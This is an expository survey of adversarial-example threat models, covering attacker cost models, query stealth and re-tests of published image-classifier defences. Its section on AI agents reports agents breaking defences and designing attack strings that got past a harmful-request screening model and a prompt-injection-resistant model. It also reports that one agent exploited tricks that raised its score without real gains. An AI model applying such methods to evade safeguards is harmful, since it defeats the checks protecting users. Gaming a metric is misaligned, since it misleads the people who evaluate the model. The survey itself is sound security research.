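An intruder might wear patterned glasses so that a face recognition system at a guarded entrance mistakes him for someone with access. He has to start from his own face, and each failed attempt may get him arrested. The share of people who could get in with the right glasses is therefore useful to know, and robust accuracy measures something close to it. That share is less useful if a group of intruders can buy the same system, test it privately and send whichever member can fool it.

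In the other case, a propagandist wants to get a faked picture past a synthetic-media detector. Many pictures would do the same political damage, and the propagandist can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one passes. Even a detector that is 99 per cent accurate on random samples could do badly against this attacker, and passing it would make the successful fake more credible.

The simplest use of this freedom is to submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If the model's error rate on such inputs is r, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one error in n tries is

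1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 5 per cent, 45 tries give a 90 per cent chance of an error. If a defence against small perturbations raises r to 13 per cent, an increase slightly above the largest gap that *VanillaBench* measured, 17 tries give the same chance. Gilmer and colleagues list eleven papers whose defences increased test error, and conclude that the defended models are more vulnerable to the test set attack than undefended ones.

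An attacker who wants a particular wrong label needs more tries. Goodfellow roughly estimates the chance of success on each try as r divided by the number of labels. With ten labels and r = 5 per cent, the attacker needs about 460 tries for a 90 per cent chance of success. Speech recognition has so many possible outputs that the attack is hardly a threat when the attacker wants a specific one.

Some people attack this way for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected posts by users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, apparently without any expertise in machine learning.

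### Goodfellow's dissent

In a separate passage of the paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors' treatment of the test set attack. They argue that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space. Goodfellow answers that volume is usually irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each starting point, and all these images together have a volume of zero. Most undefended models still get them wrong, and anyone with the gradient can find them. He thinks a model's security depends more on whether its errors are easy to find, can be repeated and also occur in other models.

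He also rejects ordinary test error as the default measure, because the test set may not resemble what the model will meet in use. Developers should instead estimate how often the model will be under attack. Suppose an undefended classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary inputs and on every attacked one, while a defended classifier is wrong on 13 per cent and 50 per cent. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, the two overall error rates are

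undefended: 0.05(1 − p) + 1.00p
defended: 0.13(1 − p) + 0.50p

The two classifiers have equal error rates when p, the share of inputs that are attacks, is about 14 per cent. Above that share, the defended classifier makes fewer errors. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for three real models. One defence was worth using if at least 7.1 per cent of inputs were attacks, and another was not the best choice at any share.

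The calculation does not settle the dispute, because it assumes that attackers alter random images within the norm ball. The hypothetical defended classifier is worse at every value of p against attackers who submit unaltered images until one works. A developer therefore has to know which attackers to expect before giving up ordinary accuracy for robustness.

### Distance and perception

The usual justification for a norm ball is that people cannot see changes inside it, or at least that such changes don't alter the input's meaning. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) says it is widely accepted that controlling geometric distance is crucial for preserving an image's meaning. But distance matches perception poorly, since people can notice some small changes and miss some large ones.

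A viewer would hardly notice if a CIFAR-10 picture that is black on the left and white on the right were shifted sideways by one pixel. But the shift flips a column of 32 pixels from one colour to the other, which changes 96 values by their full range. The change is 255 intensity steps in the L∞ norm, compared with the usual limit of eight, and √96, or about 9.8, in the L2 norm, compared with a limit of 0.5.

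A change that alters an image's meaning can also be as small in L2 norm as one that nobody sees. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph. In one, a pineapple replaces the bird. The other has imperceptible random noise of the same L2 size. Any L2 ball around the original that contains the noisy version also contains the pineapple version, so a larger ε does not solve the problem.

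Gilmer and colleagues point out that what people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they expect a trick. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports human trials in which people were poor at detecting weak perturbations but much better at detecting those of 8/255. The standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 therefore allows some changes that people notice but excludes the one-pixel shift.

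A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is out of reach. Tramèr and colleagues define a distance as aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Anyone with such a distance could classify every new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example, so building the distance is as hard as classifying images perfectly. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate human judgements of similarity, but attackers can fool those networks too.

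Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper approximation in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They call a direction unsafe if moving an image far enough along it changes the true label. They then measure a change δ by how far it goes in the worst such direction:

d(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image in the direction u, and g(x, u) is the distance at which the true label changes in that direction. Suppose an image has only one unsafe direction, and the true label changes at a distance of 10 in that direction. A change of length 8 scores 0.8 if it is in that direction and zero if it is at right angles to it.

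Nobody knows the true boundary, so the method estimates unsafe directions from training images with other labels. In one example, heavy noise, blur and a change of colour saturation each have an L∞ size of 240/255 and leave a picture of a rose hip recognisable. The new measure gives these changes low scores, but it gives a high score to another change of the same L∞ size that turns the picture into a different class. The set of allowed changes is convex, so existing attacks such as AutoAttack can search it with few modifications.

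### When the right answer changes

The formula for an attack keeps the original label y, so if an allowed change turns a 3 into something people read as a 5, the formula treats "3" as correct and "5" as an error.

Tramèr and colleagues built such images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image task with models trained to resist large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training images for the closest example of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used that example to decide which pixels to change. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit.

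| L∞ limit | Method | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

The researchers gave the images to a classifier with a certificate that at least 87 per cent of its test predictions would stay correct under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, as expected from the proof. However, it agreed with the people who had looked at the altered images only 63 per cent of the time, and only 12 per cent of the time on the hand-edited images, so many of the answers guaranteed by the proof are wrong even though the proof is correct.

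Training against small perturbations made this kind of error more common. Some of the program's images at a limit of 0.3 now looked like a different digit to people. An undefended network agreed with people on 33 per cent of these images, while Mądry and colleagues' network, which they trained with PGD at that limit, agreed on none. The samples are small, but across a range of models, stronger training produced less agreement. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data helped, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

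The evidence is weaker for colour photographs, where the usual limit is 8/255, about a tenth of 0.3 or 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and another in which a change of 16/255 made a cat resemble the print on a shower curtain. At 8/255, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks on one image classifier "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well, for example from a house to a road. This was only one model, but it suggests that in some successful attacks on the best classifiers, the classifier's changed answer may not be an error.

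Tramèr and colleagues kept a limit on the size of the change even for their own attack. Without one, an attacker could start with an 8 and submit any ordinary digit that the model already misreads as an 8, which would show nothing new. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave the model's label the same, to measure the gap between models and people. The paper describes it as an open question whether training against small changes helps with these large ones.

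### Three ways to count an error

A definition can drop the fixed label by comparing the model's answer with something else. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use into three kinds. Let f(x) be the model's label for an input x, c(x) the true label, and x′ the altered input. Under the prediction-change definition, an attack succeeds if f(x′) differs from f(x). Under the corrupted-instance definition, which the usual formula uses, it succeeds if f(x′) differs from c(x), the true label of the original. Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if f(x′) differs from c(x′), the true label of the altered input.

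The table applies each definition to an image of a 3.

| What the altered image shows | Model's answer before and after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 3 | 3, then 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| a 5 | 3, then 3 | no | no | yes |
| a 5 | 3, then 5 | yes | yes | no |
| a 3 | 8, then 8 | no | yes | yes |

All three agree if the model classified the original correctly and no allowed change alters the true label, but otherwise they can differ. The third row shows why even an ideal classifier can have adversarial examples under the corrupted-instance definition, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises a related puzzle. If the model misclassifies the original but classifies a neighbouring image correctly, one could equally regard the original as an adversarial version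 of its neighbour.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one under which every adversarial example is a mistake by the classifier. They also use it to prove a limit on the robustness of any classifier whose inputs are random strings of n bits. If the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits when n is 10,000, can raise the error rate to 50 per cent. These figures do not transfer to photographs, which are not random bits, but the result shows that a classifier can have a low error rate even when most inputs are close to one it gets wrong.

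Muthukumar and colleagues use the same idea in their definition of an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation must leave the input valid, keep its true label and cause a misclassification, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial perturbations. When they measure robust accuracy, however, they compare each answer with the original label, and they say that this score measures stability rather than correctness.

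*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually have no labels for altered inputs, so they cannot measure the error-region version. The norm-ball definition avoids this problem by assuming that every input in the ball has the same label as the original. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped that a solution to this toy problem would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the best solutions train directly on the measure and seem not to carry over.

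The toy problem has remained popular. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still uses a fixed label and an L∞ limit of 8/255, which it calls the most common case for CIFAR. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) acknowledges that norms model perception imperfectly but favours them because they make the threat model mathematically explicit. A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, guesses that researchers like the problem because it fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of any application. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), an essay on Gilmer and colleagues' paper, compares these researchers to people who search for a lost key only under a streetlight.

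### Inputs without an original

Human judges can replace both the norm and the fixed label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any picture that is unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. They may alter a photograph, generate an image or try ordinary photographs until one works. An attack succeeds if the judges all agree on the label and the model confidently gives the other label.

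The model may also abstain, but it must answer correctly on at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures, which stops developers from submitting a model that abstains on everything. Attackers have the model's code and parameters. One confident mistake is enough to break a defence, so defences are judged on their worst case rather than on an average over random starting points. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

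Because people have to judge the attacks, each team may submit only ten a day, whereas an automated test within a norm ball can score thousands of images. The task also has to be one on which people never disagree, which rules out many tasks that matter in practice.

Later papers often use "unrestricted" in a weaker sense. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing unrestricted adversarial images on people, criticises the literature for using the term imprecisely. Its definition drops the norm limit but keeps a reference image, a single true label that the model gets right, and the requirement that people do not perceive the change. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* likewise holds that an unrestricted example must stay faithful to the original's meaning. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, these attackers still receive a starting point, unlike the attacker in the birds-and-bicycles task.

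### One round or many

The standard rules also fix the order of play. The developer finishes the model, the attacker responds to it, and the game ends.

Gilmer and colleagues note that the developer has a large advantage if the attacker must move first. Any attack method that ignores the model's parameters produces a stable distribution of inputs, which the developer can sample and train on. If the attacker responds to the parameters, the developer has no such distribution to learn. In spam and malware, both sides move repeatedly, so a defence can be worthwhile even if attackers later get around it. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that other researchers designed to resist deliberate misspellings, because spammers were using them at the time. The filter would still fail in the worst case.

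A model that never changes is especially vulnerable when an attacker can make many attempts, because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. In his 2019 paper, Goodfellow argues that randomising the model's answers does not solve this. If the true label is not the model's most likely answer for some input, an attacker who keeps sending that input will cause an error at least half the time. He proposes dynamic models, which keep changing after deployment.

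His simplest example is a model that memorises every input it receives and abstains when one is repeated. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, so the test set attack cannot raise the error rate above its ordinary level. Abstaining does little harm in some applications. For example, a spam filter can treat any message it abstains on as spam.

Goodfellow does not recommend this defence for real use. Two people may receive the same legitimate email, and the filter would abstain on the second copy. Attackers could add a little noise to each copy, and developers would then have to reject near-duplicates too. An attacker with a private copy of the model could also prepare a long list of different inputs that it misclassifies and use each one once. He expects a workable defence to combine a changing model with abstention, query limits and requests for human labels.

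*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated game in which the learner can abstain. In each round, the learner sees either an ordinary input drawn at random or one that the attacker has made up, and does not know which. The attacker does not have to start from an existing input or stay within a set distance of one, and the right answer is always the true label of the input shown. The learner predicts one of two labels or abstains. Wrong predictions count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs.

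Letting the learner abstain makes a large difference. If the attacker picks every input and the learner must always answer, there is no limit to how many mistakes it can make, even on a rule as simple as whether a number exceeds an unknown threshold.

When the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, Blanchard and colleagues prove that for any β > 0 it can guarantee

mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)
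expected abstentions on ordinary inputs ≤ 2T/β

The number d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family of possible rules can label in every combination. It is 3 for rules that draw a straight line through a plane. With β = T = 1,000,000, such a learner makes at most 144 mistakes in a million rounds and abstains on at most about two ordinary inputs, on average, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

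The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and computes a number that measures the remaining uncertainty. For each new input, it works out what that number would be after either label. If both results are large, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that gives the larger result, so a mistake reduces the number to at most three-quarters of its previous value. The number starts below (1 + β)ᵈ and cannot fall below 1, which limits how many mistakes the learner can make.

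The guarantee is weaker if the learner does not know what ordinary inputs look like. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) shows that learning is still possible for every family with a finite d if the attacker fixes the made-up inputs in advance. Its bound on mistakes over T rounds grows as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduce both mistakes and abstentions to the order of √T for a fixed d, and prove that no learner can do better on both counts for every family. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from about 32,000 mistakes to 1,000. Similar guarantees against attackers who react to the learner's answers exist only for certain families, including linear classifiers.

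The theory assumes that one rule in the family labels every input correctly, which excludes ambiguous images. It also assumes that the learner receives the true label after each prediction, but a spam filter receives corrections for many of its mistakes only if recipients report them.

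## Cost models: when an attack is worth making

The formal definition assigns zero cost to every input in the perturbation set S(x) and, by forbidding all other inputs, in effect assigns them infinite cost. Real attackers need time, skill, computing and accounts, and they risk a penalty if caught. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled a spammer who incurs a cost for every change to a message, but few later papers report what an attack would cost.

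### The attacker's choice

Let G be the value of a successful attack to the attacker, s its chance of success and E the cost of the effort. Let q be the chance of getting caught and K the cost of getting caught. An attacker who weighs these up goes ahead only if

s·G − E − q·K > max(0, U)

The left side is the attack's expected payoff, and U is the payoff of the best alternative, which need not involve the model. If two methods are equally likely to succeed and equally risky, the attacker chooses the one that needs less effort.

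Suppose someone wants to get a banned advertisement past a social network's image filter. Getting caught costs $10, the price of a new account.

| Method | Chance of success | Effort | Chance of getting caught | Payoff if G = $200 | Payoff if G = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute a small change with gradients | 90% | $500 | 10% | −$321 | $1,299 |
| Crop the picture and add a border | 30% | $5 | 70% | $48 | $588 |
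| Email it to a bought list | 20% | $10 | 0% | $30 | $390 |

An attacker who only wanted to maximise the chance of fooling the filter would compute gradients in both cases. For a $200 advertisement, that loses money, and cropping is the best choice. Computing gradients becomes the best choice if the advertisement is worth $2,000, or if the attacker can reuse the work on at least four $200 advertisements. Crude attacks by people with little to gain are therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker would do.

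Gilmer and colleagues apply this reasoning to stop signs subtly altered to fool self-driving cars. Altering a sign this way takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual model. Knocking the sign over takes no expertise, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. Gilmer and colleagues also think an intruder facing both a camera and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

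The attacker's alternatives can change, however. If the network's filter learns to handle cropped pictures, the option in the second row of the table gets worse and the one in the first row may become the best. Unless someone measures the terms of the inequality, one can also make almost any attack look rational afterwards by choosing suitable values for them. Contests in which people try to get phishing pages past a detector can provide some evidence of how much time and skill an attack takes.

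A defence can work by changing any of these terms, even if the model makes mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues note that a faulty malware detector may be useful if it relies on features that are expensive for attackers to alter. A credit card check at sign-up raises the cost of each new account, and regular retraining limits how often attackers can reuse their work.

### The defender's break-even

A company has to decide whether to replace its normal model with a robust one, trained to withstand attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the expected cost of errors under each. Let A be the normal model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ. If every attack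 on the normal model succeeds, the expected costs per input are

normal: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
robust: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The robust model is cheaper if

cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z

The left side is the saving on attacks, and the right side is the cost of the extra errors on ordinary inputs. Solving for z gives the largest accuracy loss that the company should accept:

z < cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

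(The simplified equation that Raff and colleagues print, in both the preprint and the version published in 2025, has cₙ where their first equation implies cₙz.)

If both kinds of error cost the same, the condition becomes z < A·p. A company whose normal model is 95 per cent accurate and that expects 1 per cent of inputs to be attacks should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. The table gives the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for other costs and attack rates.

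| Cost of an error caused by an attacker | 0.1% attacks | 1% attacks | 10% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as an ordinary error | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 10 times as much | 0.9 | 8.7 | 50.0 |
| 100 times as much | 8.6 | 47.7 | 87.2 |

If 1 per cent of inputs are attacks and the cost ratio is 100, the company should accept a loss of almost 48 points in accuracy on ordinary inputs. It would do better with a robust model that gets more than half of them wrong than with a normal model that attackers always beat.

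Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies do not build a robust model. But they also say it is unrealistic to assume that attacks and ordinary errors cost the same, since the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. A bank that mistakenly approves an ordinary loan can often recover the money, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. Robust CIFAR-10 models typically lose 4.8 to 7.8 points of accuracy. If 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, that loss is far too large when all errors cost the same, but acceptable when an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error. The recommendation therefore depends on attacks being rare or costing the company little, which each company has to establish for itself.

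The researchers use their own judgement to rate how likely different attacks are. They consider evasion impractical for an attacker who would need full knowledge of the model, but realistic for one with less access. In the realistic cases, they accept that a robust model can be an important defence. When they review individual cases, they make a similar exception for products that attackers can take apart.

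They suggest that companies audit a random sample of predictions to find a probable upper limit on p, the share of inputs that are attacks. If auditors check 3,000 inputs and find no attacks, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.1 per cent, provided the auditors would recognise an attack.

Robust training also costs more. Raff and colleagues put the computing cost at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of normal training. If D is the extra cost per prediction and all errors cost the same amount c, the robust model pays only if

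c(Ap − z) > D

Suppose the robust model costs an extra $100,000 over ten million predictions, or one cent each. With A = 95 per cent, p = 1 per cent and z = 0.5 points, each error must cost at least $2.22 for the robust model to be worthwhile. If z exceeds Ap, the robust model makes more errors overall, so it isn't worthwhile at any cost per error.

### If the robust model fails too

The calculation's most generous assumption is that robust models stop nearly all attacks. Raff and colleagues say that they assume all attacks on the robust model fail, although their equation lets it get attacked inputs wrong at its ordinary error rate. Robust accuracy is usually much lower than ordinary accuracy. If r is the share of attacked inputs that the robust model gets right, it is worth having when

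p/(1 − p) > cₙz / (cₐr)

Suppose a normal model has 95 per cent accuracy, a robust one has 89 per cent, and all errors cost the same. Under Raff and colleagues' equation, r, the robust model's accuracy under attack, is also 89 per cent, and the robust model is worth using if attacks make up at least 6.3 per cent of inputs. This break-even share rises only to 7.9 per cent if r is 70 per cent, which is close to the best of the ten CIFAR-10 models in *Auto-ART*, but it reaches 37.5 per cent if r is 10 per cent.

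The r that matters is accuracy on the inputs that attackers actually send, which may be far below the score within a norm ball.

The calculation also treats the attack rate p as fixed, but attackers respond to their chances of success. A robust model may deter some of them, and a weak one may attract more as its weakness becomes known. The attack rate under the old model can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate under a new one.

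A similar comparison from 2018, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, included a defence called logit pairing. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar raw scores to an image and its attacked version. They reported that this raised accuracy against a white-box PGD attack on ImageNet from 1.5 to 27.9 per cent. In the comparison, logit pairing is worth using only if at least 7.1 per cent of inputs are attacks. A model trained with PGD had better ordinary accuracy than logit pairing and resisted attack better than the undefended model, but at every attack rate one of those two did better.

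The 7.1 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest. It came from a ten-step attack, and a later paper is titled *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). If a stronger attack halved the defence's advantage under attack, the break-even would rise to about 13 per cent.

### What a query costs

Researchers usually measure the effort a black-box attack takes by counting its queries. One of the first attacks that needed only the predicted label made more than 100,000 queries. Later ones cut that number by a factor of ten to a thousand.

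Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total is a poor measure of cost. A social network hardly notices a user who uploads holiday photographs, but may suspend one whose uploads its filter keeps flagging as prohibited. They therefore write the cost as

cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost when the filter flags it. In tests on ImageNet, a query counted as flagged if the model still gave the original label. At least half of the queries in every existing attack were flagged. RayS, an efficient attack, needed only 328 queries, but 244 of them were flagged.

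Many of these queries come from searching for the point where the model's answer changes. Suppose there are 1,000 steps between an acceptable picture and a prohibited one. A binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the range and discards half, needs about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them. An attacker who starts at the acceptable end and moves one step at a time may need 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move about 32 steps at a time until the filter flags a query, then return to the last unflagged picture and move one step at a time. That takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

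The researchers used this approach to build stealthier versions of existing attacks and tried one on a commercial detector of adult images. They estimated the number of accounts from Meta's published rules, under which a user gets a one-day restriction after seven violations.

| Attack on the commercial detector | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed | Cost if c₀ = 1 and c_flagged = 1,000 |
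|---|---|---|---|---|
| original RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 | 172,225 |
| stealthy RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 | 79,311 |

The original attack uses fewer queries, but the stealthy version costs less than half as much. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query on large social networks costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They base this on published limits for uploads and violations, and call it an educated guess. They did not attack Meta, and every query to the detector they attacked costs the same.

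Stealth can be expensive because it can require many more queries. For attacks with an L2 limit, the stealthy versions made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones also cost money, so attackers need to balance flagged and unflagged queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Attacks through a substitute model need no queries to the target, but they succeed less often.

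### Attacks designed by AI agents

Expertise is a large part of the cost of a gradient-based attack, especially against an unfamiliar defence. AI agents, language models that can write and run programs, could supply that expertise cheaply.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on published defences against adversarial images. They collected 51 working implementations from research code and gave each one to an agent, which had to produce 1,000 altered images within the usual norm limits. An attack succeeded if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best agent succeeded against 11 of the 51. A different model did best on 24 tidier versions written as teaching exercises, breaking 18.

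The agents had to complete four stages for each defence. The best agent got 31 defences running, made 22 differentiable, took one gradient step against 13 and extended this to a full PGD attack against 11, so most of its failures came before it had a usable gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written with an old version of one software library.

The language models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence to run. Even at the higher price, 11 successes in 51 attempts comes to about $17 per broken defence, not counting the hardware or the researchers' work on the agent. Some of the defences already had published attacks, although giving an agent the relevant paper did not help much. The models date from early 2025, so the success rate is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

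A year later, *Claudini* (2026) had agents design new attack algorithms. The researchers gave an agent more than 30 published methods for finding a string of text that makes a language model produce a chosen output. For about 100 rounds, the agent wrote a new method, measured its loss within a fixed computing budget, and used the result to design the next. Against a model that screens requests for harmful content, the best new method succeeded on 80 per cent of test requests, compared with 47.5 per cent for the best published one. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 100 and 82 per cent, even though the agent had developed its methods on other models.

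Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published ideas, and agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. In one run the agent began using tricks, such as trying many random starting points, that improved its score but not its results on new targets. All the methods need the target's gradients, so they do not directly help someone who can only send queries to a commercial service. The researchers see limited potential for serious misuse and argue that every new defence should have to withstand attacks designed this way.

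Other researchers have automated attacks that do not need gradients. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite prompt injections with a small query budget. On one agent, the rewritten injections got past four of five defences that had stopped almost all fixed attacks. *APEX* (2026) tried the same tool on an agent built on a different model, where it added little to the original attacks. The paper limits this result to that combination.

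Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much persistence helps attackers. Their attacking models succeeded in at most 1 per cent of contests with one round, and in 7.9 to 16.8 per cent with 15 rounds, when they could learn from earlier replies. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they used three times the budget, and so more budget per distinct success.

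Automation mainly reduces E, the cost of effort. If an agent cut that cost from $500 to $20 for the gradient attack on the image filter, the attack's payoff on a $200 advertisement would rise from −$321 to $159, and the attacker would choose it over cropping. The attacker would still need a copy of the filter or a good substitute. An agent that searched by querying the live filter would lose accounts as a person would.

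## Re-tests of published defences: the case for assuming a strong attacker

Cost models suggest that many attackers would never bother to compute a gradient. Researchers who test defences still assume an attacker who fully knows the model and the defence and pays nothing for computing. The main evidence for this assumption is that when researchers attacked published defences again, most of the defences failed.

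### Three sets of re-tests

An attack is adaptive if its designer knows the defence it has to beat. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, designed such attacks against ten detectors from seven papers. A detector tries to recognise altered images so that the system can reject them, rather than trying to label them correctly.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed robustness in the white-box setting without offering a proof. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, chosen to cover a wide range of ideas.

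| Re-test | Defences | Adaptive tests in the original papers | Result of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | almost none | 5 added no robustness, 3 added a little, 2 helped only on simple images |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | about a third | 6 failed completely, 1 failed partly, 2 met their claims |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | nearly all | all 13 fell well short of their claims |

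The third column gives Tramèr and colleagues' estimates for each year. By 2020 nearly everyone was running adaptive tests, and the defences still failed.

One of the 2017 detectors was a digit classifier with an eleventh label, "adversarial". It caught 98.5 per cent of altered images that an attacker had made for the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack against the network with eleven labels. The attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

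The 2020 attacks needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues found that the original evaluations had mostly misapplied known ones. One defence rejected an image if a gradient attack took too many steps to change its label, but the code for that attack left out the sign operation that PGD normally uses. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that the model misclassified them with high confidence, then moved each one back towards the original until it passed the defence's checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero.

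In another case, the re-testers thought at first that the original evaluation had been done correctly. The defence had a separate detector for each label, and only the detector for the classifier's chosen label could reject the image. The original attack wasted part of its allowed change on the other detectors. An attack that aimed at one wrong label at a time cut robust accuracy from 30 to 11 per cent.

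The authors of twelve of the thirteen papers confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

### Masked gradients

A gradient attack uses the gradient of the loss to find changes to an image that increase the loss. A defence masks the gradient if it makes the gradient useless for this search but altered images that fool the model still exist. Athalye and colleagues found this effect in seven of the nine defences they examined.

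Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. If an attacker nudges the pixel to 0.69, the code stays the same, so the slope is zero. At 0.71, the seventh digit flips. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the model's answer, but computed the slopes as if each jump were a gentle ramp. These slopes were slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 50 per cent to zero.

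Randomness can also mask a gradient. One defence resized and padded every image at random, so the gradient for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. The paper proposing this defence described an attack over a large number of choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over a sample of choices, which reduced accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

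Other defences clean up the image through a long computation before classifying it. The slope passes back through every step, and if each of 100 steps shrinks it by a tenth, about 0.003 per cent of it remains. One such defence had a claimed accuracy of 46 per cent, which fell to 9 per cent when the attacker passed the slopes back through the cleaning step unchanged.

Developers often mask gradients by accident, and a test can reveal the problem without anyone understanding its cause. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

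- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attacker who can only send queries does better than one who knows the parameters.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guesses within the perturbation set find errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger limit does not raise the attack's success rate.

In each case, an attacker who should do better does no better, or does worse. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can also do anything a querying attacker can, so the best white-box attack must be at least as good as the best black-box one. If a black-box attack does better in the results, the white-box search has failed to find the best attack.

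The thermometer paper contained this sign. It reported 80 per cent accuracy under a white-box attack for a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Images made for a different network, without access to the defended one, had already lowered accuracy to 67 per cent. The new attack lowered it to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent that Mądry and colleagues' network kept with adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one. *Auto-ART* now checks for a gap between white-box and black-box results before it runs its main tests.

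Both of the defences that met their claims in 2018 relied on adversarial training. The accuracy claimed for the second was much lower than for its rivals, about 16 per cent at a smaller limit, because it had already been properly attacked.

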